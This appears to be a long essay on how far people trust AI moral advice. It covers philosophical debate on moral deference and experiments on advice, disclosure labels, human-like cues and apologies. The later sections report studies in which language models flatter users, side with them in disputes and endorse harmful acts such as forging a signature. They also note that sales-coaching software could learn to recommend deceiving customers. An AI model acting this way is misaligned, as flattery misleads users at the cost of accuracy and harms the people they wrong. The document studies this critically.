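Some moral questions have agreed answers. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable for an official to lie to claimants about their right to appeal, and a chatbot that recommended the lie would be wrong. Researchers could test a chatbot on hundreds of such cases. But people mostly want advice about unclear cases, and a perfect score on easy questions may be a poor predictor of how well the chatbot handles hard ones.

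### Four possible standards

One way to assess the adviser is to count how often it agrees with experts. The Dutch study in which an ambulance nurse judged bed allocations used a standard of this kind. But the philosopher Alison Hills points out in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts. People who have studied ethics all their lives still disagree about euthanasia and eating meat, so the adviser's score would depend on who chose the panel. An adviser could also score badly because it was right before the experts were, as an opponent of slavery might have done if a panel of respected clergymen had judged him in 1700. The standard works better for narrow questions, where Hills notes that we only need somebody with the experience and judgement to be right about the matter at hand. For the official's chatbot, a colleague who has dealt with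 hundreds of undeclared gifts might be a fair benchmark.

Consistency is easier to test, because nobody needs to know the right answers. An adviser should give the same answer to the same question however the user words it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that an early version of ChatGPT changed its advice on sacrificing one life to save five when the question was worded differently. Tests like this can set an upper limit on accuracy. If an adviser gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same yes-or-no question in 40 per cent of dilemmas, one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at most 80 per cent of all its answers can be right. But a consistent adviser can still be a bad one. A chatbot that always recommended refusing foreigners would pass. And if an adviser treats an undeclared gift differently from an undeclared loan, we can't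 call that inconsistent without making a moral judgement about whether the difference matters.

The adviser could instead ask what the user cares about and recommend whatever follows from it. This respects the user but does little to protect the claimant, since an official who disliked foreigners would get advice that reflected that dislike. A chatbot that flattered its users might also score well by this standard. The Dutch researchers also found that people's stated values are an unreliable guide to what they care about. Park and colleagues' participants often chose advisers that shared their reasons but not their decision.

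The official can still judge the advice by the reasons given for it. Suppose the chatbot recommends paying because the gift does not affect the claimant's entitlement and a refusal would leave two children without heating. The official can look up the rule, check the family's circumstances, and ask whether the chatbot has overlooked anybody, such as claimants who declared their gifts honestly. These checks can expose bad advice, but often more than one answer passes them. A fluent chatbot can also give plausible reasons for either decision, whether or not those reasons shaped its answer.

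How much these standards can achieve depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Moral realists think there are, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Agreement with experts depends most on moral facts, because an expert is someone who gets the facts right more often than other people. Without them, a panel's verdict shows only what the panel thinks, although a department could still adopt it as policy. Fit with the user's values doesn't depend on moral facts. Consistency barely depends on them, since contradictory advice is useless to anyone who has to act on it, though the 80 per cent limit assumes that each question has a right answer. Checking the chatbot's reasons mostly involves ordinary facts about rules and households, but the claim that the children's heating matters more than a mistake on a form requires either moral facts or values that the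 people concerned share.

The official doesn't have to settle any of this before using the chatbot. They can trust it on benefit rules as far as its record on them warrants, and treat its weighing of heating against honesty as a suggestion. This applies Lee and See's idea of functional specificity to the parts of a single answer.

### The case against moral deference

To defer to someone is to adopt a conclusion purely on their word. We do this constantly with train times and medicines, but many philosophers find it odd to do it with right and wrong. Hills asks us to imagine wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. It would be fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, or to ask for the friend's arguments and assess them. But it seems strange simply to accept the friend's verdict and act on it.

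Hills's explanation is that a bare verdict cannot provide moral understanding, which is a set of abilities that take practice. An official who understands why the advance should be paid can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and work out the conclusion from the reasons. They can do the same for a similar case, such as a claimant who forgot to mention a loan.

Understanding helps people get the next case right, but Hills also thinks it affects the value of what they do now. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first did something morally worthy. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well but has not acted on the reasons that make the action right, so Hills thinks the action isn't morally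 worthy either.

Hills also discusses Howell's view that deference is bad for the character. A virtuous person's judgements, feelings and motives fit together, whereas someone who has only been told that leniency is right may pay the claimant without sympathy. Hills doubts that this problem is peculiar to deference, since people who "just see" that they should help the needy can be equally unmoved. Accepting good advice might also be the first step towards caring.

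Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents the oddity of moral deference as a problem for realists. If moral facts are like other facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be as normal as deferring to a chemist. The puzzle doesn't rule out all moral deference, and McGrath (2023) later argues that the fact that someone holds a moral view can sometimes be a good reason to adopt it, even when that person has no extra information about the non-moral facts.

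*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that realists can explain why deferring on moral questions looks suspicious. On its account, such deference resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than we are to know the answer, and deferring to a peer would be odd in chemistry too. If this is right, the objection to deference weakens whenever we have good evidence that an adviser is better placed than we are.

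Even Hills does not think deference is always wrong. Hills borrows Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising all but blatant cases. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, although he could not see why. Hills agrees that people with badly flawed judgement may do better to follow someone else's, just as a person who can't stop at one glass of wine may do better not to copy a friend who can.

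### Deferring to avoid wronging others

The philosopher David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*, arguing that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Suppose the official makes the wrong decision in three out of ten cases like the undeclared gift, while an experienced colleague would do so in only one. An official who acts on their own judgement instead of the colleague's wrongs two more claimants in every ten. On Enoch's view, deferring to the colleague would be admirable and may even be required.

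Enoch accepts that deference still seems "fishy", and traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgements. A good official worries about the two cold children as well as about doing whatever turns out to be right, but one who defers might have only the more abstract concern. Enoch also thinks that we are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, not just another person's bare verdict.

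Both sides raise a real concern, but the person who defers bears most of the loss of understanding, while the people affected by the decision get most of the reduction in risk. A claimant who can't pay the rent has little reason to care whether the official's decision had moral worth. Enoch's point about risk should therefore usually count for more when the decision affects other people. Understanding matters more in a decision about one's own life, such as whether to forgive an unfaithful partner. The two considerations also overlap, because an official who always defers may lose the ability to notice when the adviser is wrong, which would harm later claimants.

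A chatbot makes the problem of understanding easier in one way, because it can explain its recommendation at any length and keep answering objections. An official who tests those explanations is taking advice in a way that Hills accepts. Enoch's argument is harder to apply, because it requires an adviser that is less likely to be wrong than the user, and the official has no record to show that the chatbot is. Its agreement with experienced colleagues on past cases would be some evidence. A chatbot's errors can also spread further than a colleague's, since one that is too strict about undeclared gifts could affect every office that uses it rather than just one.

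These arguments suggest that users should ask how good an adviser is and why it recommends what it does, but experiments on moral advice have found that people often don't.

### Convicts and algorithms trained on convicts

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested whether people follow moral advice from an algorithm they have reason to distrust. They ran three online experiments with Americans and analysed the answers of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, they were recruiters who thought the stranger better qualified for a job but felt obliged to the friend. In the others, they decided which of two suspicious firms to raid, or who should get the next place on a kidney waiting list.

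An adviser then told participants either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was not. They knew nobody would find out whether they followed the advice. They answered by moving a slider between the friend and the stranger, and the table counts everyone who ended up on the friend's side.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend after hearing it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend after hearing it was acceptable |
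|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored the convict's advice, but the algorithm that imitated convicts influenced them about as much as an impartial human did. No adviser appears to have changed most people's decisions. Even after hearing that it was acceptable to favour the friend, a majority in every group chose the stranger. But the algorithm imitating convicts seems to have changed the decisions of about one person in five.

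Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much. That is probably right, although participants may have had a better reason for their behaviour than the researchers allow. The algorithm drew on the judgements of many convicts, while the human adviser was a single convict, and a view that many people share might seem more reliable even if they are criminals. In this experiment, the researchers also tested the algorithm first and the convict afterwards, instead of assigning people at random to one or the other. Men made up more than 60 per cent of those who heard from the convict and less than half of those who heard from the algorithm. The difference in influence remained when the researchers controlled for sex and age, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

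About three-quarters of the participants said they would have made the same decision without the advice, but more than half thought that most other participants would have decided differently. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports similar confidence among ChatGPT's users in the same researchers' 2023 study. There, 80 per cent said that ChatGPT's statements had not influenced them, although their answers tended to agree with what they had read. People who believe that advice has no effect on them have little reason to check whether it is any good, which is a problem for safeguards that depend on a human to question a machine's recommendations.

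### Advice without reasons

*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026), by the same team, found little sign that a chatbot's arguments explain its influence. The 1,269 participants considered the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push one person into its path. Some received advice with an argument and others only the verdict. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human moral adviser. Participants accepted the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whoever they thought had given it.

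Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone torn between two terrible options may welcome any advice that settles the matter, even without an argument to support it. Human advice offers the same escape, but a chatbot is available at any hour and will advise on almost anything.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. Participants could also see for themselves that pushing would save more people and that it would mean killing somebody, so a written argument may have added little. A dilemma with less familiar arguments would better test whether reasons matter.

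Landes and colleagues had participants discuss everyday moral dilemmas with a real language model. Good reasons again persuaded people no more than no reasons, though patently absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In another of their experiments, neither the model's past performance nor how trustworthy people judged it to be made a difference to how persuasive it was. By contrast, when Jones and colleagues used factual questions, participants who learned the right answers became more wary of an adviser with a bad record. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of moral advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. This protects people from nonsense much better than from plausible mistakes, and they gain little understanding if they accept the conclusion without needing the reasons.

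### Cadets who changed their minds twice

Most experiments on moral advice last a few minutes and involve an adviser that the participants have never met. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets, with an average age of 19, who had each worked with the same adviser for three months. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The advisers helped the cadets gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats in simulated missions.

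At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. After they chose, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians, and they chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they made a final choice.

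The first recommendation changed the answers of 30 cadets (48 per cent). After receiving the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 (93 per cent) changed their answers again. Every cadet who changed answers at this second stage moved towards protecting civilians.

Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people follow advice at first and later reassert their own norms. About two-thirds of all the cadets did finish with their original answer. Of the 30 who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended up with a different one. The researchers describe these 14 as having integrated the new advice into a lasting change. But the first recommendation had almost no lasting effect, since only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore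 have moved past their original answer in the direction of the second recommendation.

The cadets may simply have moved towards whatever their adviser had said last. A kinder explanation is that they were open-minded and took each consideration seriously when somebody raised it. Their written comments give this second explanation some support. Most cadets wrote about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duties of soldiers, and no more than 8 per cent at either stage wrote anything like "I was following the adviser's orders". Some compromised, including one who rejected the option with the fewest deaths because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

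However, the experiments by Krügel and colleagues give reason to doubt people's reports of what influenced them. The recommendations also added no facts, since the options already stated roughly how many people would die. A cadet who had carefully weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' the first time had no obvious reason to change position twice in one sitting.

Tossell and colleagues gave all the cadets the recommendations in the same order. Reversing the order for half of them would have helped to separate open-mindedness from suggestibility. Open-minded cadets should give about the same final answer in either order, because they would have heard the same two considerations, whereas cadets who were merely suggestible would end up near whichever recommendation came last. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers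 because they took the repeated question as a sign that they should. The results are consistent with both explanations, but the speed and number of the changes indicate that suggestibility accounts for at least some of them.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answers (49 per cent), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 per cent). With so few cadets in the human group, the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The study therefore shows that a familiar robot can sway cadets, but not that it sways them as much as a person would.

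The two groups did write about their advisers differently. One cadet advised by a robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others made similar remarks. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

### Whether it helps to disclose the source

If people are wary of moral advice from computers, they might be more careful with advice when told that a computer wrote it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, and gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example so that the style would not reveal that a machine had written the answers.

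In a pilot study, people who compared the two answers without knowing who had written them preferred GPT-4's in 57 per cent of choices. A panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics preferred it in 55.5 per cent, though so few experts took part that this could easily be chance. By expert opinion, then, GPT-4 did at least respectably in 2023. But the experts judged which answer was more useful to the reader, which is not quite the same as judging which was right. The letters also came from a newspaper column, and some concerned minor matters, such as whether to move other people's unattended things on a beach.

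The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both answers and chose the more useful one. Only one of these two groups saw labels showing who had written each answer.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The letter only | 27.4% |
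| Both answers, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without labels | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues think people became less averse to the AI once they saw how good its advice was. That may be true, but they acknowledge that the groups answered different questions. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human. The effect of the labels is clearer because the two groups that read the answers saw the same texts and answered the same question. Labels made people about 7 percentage points less likely to choose the AI.

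Calibration would require people to mark down the AI's bad advice more than its good advice, so a general discount like this one is not enough. The participants did distinguish somewhat between answers. In four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI was less popular among people who had read both labelled answers than among those who had seen only the letter. In those cases, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been vague.

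Choosing the better of two answers is also different from acting on one. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did after reading advice. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that one in ten of them would receive 50 pence for each point they reported. Most first read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to lie for the money. People wrote some of the texts. The others came from GPT-J, a small language model from 2021 that the researchers had trained on the human texts. This task avoids the difficulty about standards, because almost everyone would agree on which advice encouraged honesty.

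If everyone had told the truth, the average report would have been about 3.5. These are the averages when participants did not know whether a person or an AI had written the advice:

| Advice | Written by a person | Written by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| To lie | 4.58 | 4.59 |

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so they were already cheating a little. Advice to be honest did not reduce the cheating. On a scale from complete honesty to everyone claiming a six, advice to lie moved the average from about a fifth of the way to more than two-fifths.

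Disclosure made no difference. When participants knew that an AI had written the advice to lie, their average report was 4.61. Participants also thought lying was more justifiable after reading advice to lie than after reading advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100), whether the adviser was a person or an AI. That would explain why only the advice to lie worked, since people tempted by the money can use an excuse to lie, whoever supplies it, but have no use for a reminder to be honest. It also fits the suggestion that people use advice to escape from a difficult choice, although in this case lying also earned them more money.

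Labels do not seem to protect people from bad advice, though they may still be worth having because people can reasonably want to know whether they are dealing with a machine. Leib and colleagues worried that software that listens to sales calls and coaches the staff could learn that deceiving customers is profitable and recommend it. An employer who wanted to prevent that would do better to check what the software recommends than to rely on the staff to discount its advice because it came from an AI.

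## Social cues such as human likeness, politeness and flattery

A social cue is a feature that prompts people to respond to a machine as they would to a person. Examples include faces, voices, names, courtesy, apologies and agreement. The fraud program could mark a request "high risk", or it could write, "Hello Sam, sorry to add to your pile, but this one worries me a little." Both messages give the official the same evidence of fraud, but the second may be harder to ignore.

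### Two accounts of why cues work

According to the "Computers are Social Actors" account, people apply social rules to computers automatically. In a 1990s experiment, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might be tactful to somebody's face. People can do this without mistaking the computer for a person. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) found that 975 people credited AI systems with little capacity to feel, and rated ChatGPT's about the same as a rock's. Someone who says "please" to a chatbot is probably following a habit.

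The rival account, the unique-agent hypothesis, is that people treat machines as a separate kind of partner and hold them to a standard of near-perfection. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, describe the debate between the two as still open. The accounts differ most clearly over what happens when a machine makes a mistake, such as flagging an honest claimant:

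| | People apply social rules | People expect near-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before any error | About the same as in a comparable person | Higher than in a person |
| Trust after an error | Falls about as much as it would for a person | Falls further |
| Effect of an apology | Much the same as between people | Small, unless the fault is fixed |
| Effect of adding a face or name | Small, because any machine that uses language already triggers the rules | People judge the machine more as they would a person |

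The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits the second account better. A record of errors reduced the AI adviser's influence far more than the human adviser's, but the AI had more influence to lose, and even the error-prone AI was no less persuasive than the human.

### When a cue carries information

A cue can help people calibrate their trust if it varies with something they need to know. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, gets 20 wrong, and sounds hesitant in 25 of the 100. The table compares two such chatbots, one that hesitates when it is unsure and one whose designers added hesitation at random to make it sound modest.

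| | Hesitant answers that are wrong | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation tracks uncertainty | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |
| Hesitation is random | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

The two chatbots sound hesitant equally often, but only the first one's hesitation helps users decide which answers to check. The first chatbot hesitates in 75 per cent of its wrong answers and 12.5 per cent of its right ones. The odds that an answer is wrong are therefore six times higher when it hesitates, at 3 to 2 compared with 1 to 4 for its answers overall. The second chatbot hesitates in a quarter of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones, so its tone doesn't change the odds of an error.

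A chatbot's warmth often lowers the risk people perceive without changing the actual risk, such as the chance that an order won't arrive. *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* reports an online shopping experiment in which 320 participants saw less risk when the shop's chatbot was warm. The chatbot's competence had no such effect.

People can also place unjustified trust in a machine because it seems intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, who tended to infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. Intelligence is evidence of ability, but an intelligent machine can serve anyone's interests. People may therefore trust a chatbot's morals just because it is articulate.

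Other cues are informative only if they are true. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research in which users found a chatbot more reliable and helpful after learning that it worked with a human team, apparently because they assumed that a person was accountable. That inference is sensible if the team checks the chatbot's answers, but if there is no team, the company has lied to its users.

### When designing for trust is manipulation

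A chatbot that hesitates when it is unsure gives users a reason to trust some answers more than others, but a kind voice raises trust whether the chatbot is excellent or useless. A designer who adds the voice to raise trust regardless of quality is trying to make people trust the chatbot more without giving them a reason to, which is plausibly manipulation. The designer's purpose matters because the same voice could be there for a driver who cannot look at a screen.

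One test of a social cue is whether the company would be willing to explain it to users. A satnav maker could easily tell drivers that the device speaks so that they can watch the road. A lender would be less willing to tell borrowers that it named its automated loan adviser Grace because people query fewer fees when the adviser has a name.

Defenders of social cues can reply that people don't consider a polite receptionist manipulative, even though the receptionist would be just as polite if the dentist were bad. Courtesy makes it easier to work together. In workplace research that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, participants said that a visible presence, human-like communication and an ability to learn from feedback would make an AI feel more like a colleague. Social cues might also reduce harmful under-trust. If a doctor ignores an accurate diagnostic program because they dislike machines,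 making the program friendlier might offset that bias with another and benefit patients.

This is a good defence where the designer knows that trust is too low. But a kind voice also works on people who already trust the machine too much. Showing doctors the program's record would reassure them only if the record was good, and a record is harder for a fraudster to fake than a voice. The comparison with the receptionist assumes that the person being charmed bears the risk, but when an official is charmed by a fraud-detection program, claimants bear most of it.

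### Experiments on human likeness

Human-like features have affected trust less than these worries might suggest. In *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Bailey (2025) asked people to work out where a Google Earth image came from. They had 90 seconds and received suggestions, which mostly differed, from a human teammate and an AI teammate. For some participants, the AI introduced itself as Pixie and said how much it looked forward to working with them. For others, it just gave its answer. After each of 30 rounds, participants marked which teammate had influenced them more, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

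| AI teammate | Influence when reliable | Influence when unreliable | Team's correct answers when reliable | Team's correct answers when unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | 76.8 | 61.5 | 73% | 46% |
| Human-like (Pixie) | 68.8 | 65.2 | 69% | 54% |

Participants found Pixie more human-like and more likeable than the machine-like AI, but human likeness had no significant overall effect on the AI's influence or on how much they said they trusted it. It did make them worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. Reliability raised the machine-like AI's influence by about 15 points but Pixie's by less than 4. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust in Pixie had lower resolution.

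Bailey sees this as a warning that human-like cues can lead people to over-trust an unreliable AI, but the evidence for that is weak. The unreliable AI had only slightly more influence as Pixie, a difference that could easily be chance, and participants got more answers right with the unreliable Pixie than with its machine-like counterpart. Judging from the statistics, there were only 44 participants, or 11 for each version of the AI, so the lower resolution also needs to be tested in a larger study.

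Two later experiments in the thesis suggest that an AI's social behaviour can raise or lower trust. An AI teammate that used emojis could create a sense of connection and trust, though this again depended on its reliability. An AI could also gain trust by adapting to people's social expectations, but it lost more by misjudging them.

A much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), compared chatbots with more and less human-like designs. In a comparison of about 1,200 people, those with a human-like chatbot sent it more messages, but the effect was small (a Cohen's d of 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). Human-like design did not raise trust across all groups, although an exploratory analysis found higher trust among Brazilian participants. Holbrook and colleagues likewise found that a human-like body did not make a talking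 robot more persuasive.

In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks tested whether people who meet a humanoid robot for the first time use a mental shortcut, judging its mind, morality and trustworthiness together. These judgements were linked in the first of three studies, but Banks calls the overall evidence mixed.

These null results concern average trust. A chatbot that people talk to more has more chances to influence them, even if they trust each message no more than before.

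### A tone that fits the moral choice

People may care less about whether a machine is warm than about whether its manner suits the occasion. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and described by Dolan (2026) in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. They had 447 people in China talk about stress for around six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then responded to a moral dilemma, which in some cases was a matter of life and death. It either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to cause harm.

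The chatbot's manner alone had little effect on whether people thought it could make moral choices or feel moral concern. Participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake they credited the formal one with more moral agency and moral emotion, especially if it recommended sacrificing one person to save others. They also saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that would make this sacrifice than in one that refused. Zhang suggests they took the sacrifice as a sign of concern for saving lives rather than as cold calculation.

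Zhang concludes that a chatbot's style should fit the seriousness of the situation. For example, it should not use emojis when discussing a dying patient. But the researchers wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, so its tone did not indicate how good its advice was. A developer who matched tone to the stakes could win more trust for bad recommendations as well as good ones. Zhang also says that people need clear explanations and accountability, which would give them a better basis than tone for judging the advice.

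### Apologies and the repair of trust

People who apologise admit a fault and usually imply that they will try not to repeat it. A machine's apology is evidence of improvement only if the machine has changed. An official who reads "Sorry, my mistake" from a fraud program learns nothing about its next flag. A message such as "The tax records failed to load this morning, so please ignore today's first 14 flags" identifies which flags to distrust and suggests that the rest are unaffected.

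Kargarnovin and colleagues describe an Australian aviation experiment from 2020 that supports this distinction. After a failure, transparency about the AI helped restore trust. But when a highly human-like AI admitted its mistakes, people thought it less competent than a less human-like version. The reviewers suggest that human likeness raises expectations, which makes failure more disappointing. If so, designers who make a machine more human-like to gain trust may lose more trust when it fails.

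Trust is also slow to return. In another experiment in the review, people relied less on an AI's advice when its accuracy fell, and their reliance only partly recovered after its accuracy did. The near-perfection account predicts this, but so does ordinary caution, since someone who has seen a machine fail has reason to think it could fail again. If engineers have fixed the fault, however, the remaining distrust is under-trust, and people miss out on help that would have benefited them.

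Trust is even harder to repair after a moral failure. In a military simulation, trust in an AI teammate that had acted unethically stayed low despite attempts to restore it, while trust in the human teammate held steady or rose. In a low-stakes game, however, players stayed calm despite frequent misunderstandings with an AI and said that both sides had made mistakes. Apologies may therefore work best when the stakes are low and trust needs little repair.

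### Flattery and its effect on quarrels

Sycophancy is a machine's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers train language models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of this training.

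In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers selected cases where the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature.

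Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, such as a conflict over household duties, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how participants who received sycophantic replies differed from those who did not, on scales from 1 to 7.

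| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

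Participants trusted the flattering AI more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its ability 6 to 8 per cent higher and its morality 6 to 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how far the replies changed their view of the dispute, and neither did labelling a reply as written by a person or an AI, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. The labelling result fits the social-rules account, since people responded to agreement in the same way whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

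The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and included no neutral adviser. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who felt more strongly that they were right may have been correct. "Dependence" in the title refers to what people said about using the chatbot again, not to their actual use.

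Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng as worrying that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. The experiments gave each participant only one conversation, which is too little to test that, but they show that a user's satisfaction is a poor measure of good advice. A user in a quarrel may like a flattering chatbot, while the other person, who never chose to consult it, goes without an apology.

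Because users prefer flattering models, Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model is released. Such tests would need a standard for how much agreement is too much. In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute, and a check against online workers gave similar results. Whether friends would have been more or less agreeable is unknown.

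### More trust without a change in donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that most of the human replies in that comparison came from Reddit, where people like to argue. They set up live conversations instead. After exclusions, there were 572 participants, about a quarter of them advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before making a final choice, they discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice.

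| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the user's actions | 87% | 47% | |
| Chats in which the adviser challenged them | 0% | 3% | |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The difference in trust was large (d = 0.92), but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. The AI's advice may still have affected donations, since the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of £10 to an increase of about £1 compared with no advice.

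The higher trust in the AI differs from the experiments in which people trusted human moral advisers more, but the advice differed too. In many of those experiments, participants read prepared advice. Here the human adviser was a stranger recruited online who typed about 65 words, and the AI was much more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its suggestions. Flattery seems to have played a smaller part. Among people with an AI adviser, trust correlated only weakly with how sycophantic they found it (0.22) but strongly with how rational they found it (0.80). Much of the trust may therefore have been based on cues that carried some information.

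### Reconciling the two studies

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy changed people's judgements, while Maier and colleagues found that donations stayed about the same when the adviser was more sycophantic. This may be because the first study mostly measured intentions and the second measured a choice about real money. Saying that one would apologise is easier than apologising. The effects in the first study were also smaller for people's own disputes than for imagined ones, and might shrink further if participants had to make the apology.

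The subject matter also differs. Someone in a quarrel wants to know whether they behaved badly, and agreement reassures them that they didn't. A person dividing a prize has less need of an excuse, because they can keep most of it without wronging anybody.

A better explanation is that advisers in the donation study disagreed with hardly anyone. Cheng and colleagues compared advisers that approved with advisers that condemned. The human advisers in the donation study affirmed users less often than the AI did, but when they didn't affirm users they were mostly neutral, and they almost never challenged them. Agreeing with someone's plan doesn't change it, so people with an agreeable adviser should donate about as much as people with no adviser. Flattery would then do harm by leaving out the objection a better adviser would have raised, and researchers cannot detect that harm by comparing flattering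 advisers with advisers who raise no objections.

The AI's suggestions fit this explanation. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated its users. Whether that was sycophancy depends on what one thinks people owe to charity. The AI could be seen as respecting the user's own judgement if the prize is the winner's to keep, or as failing to speak up for people at risk of malaria if the winner ought to give it away.

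A direct test would give people with real quarrels an adviser that approved, stayed neutral or objected, and count how many apologised.

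## Security and the exploitation of trust

A flattering chatbot can do harm that nobody planned. People who want to do harm are also drawn to machines that others trust, because those machines are a convenient way to reach their users.

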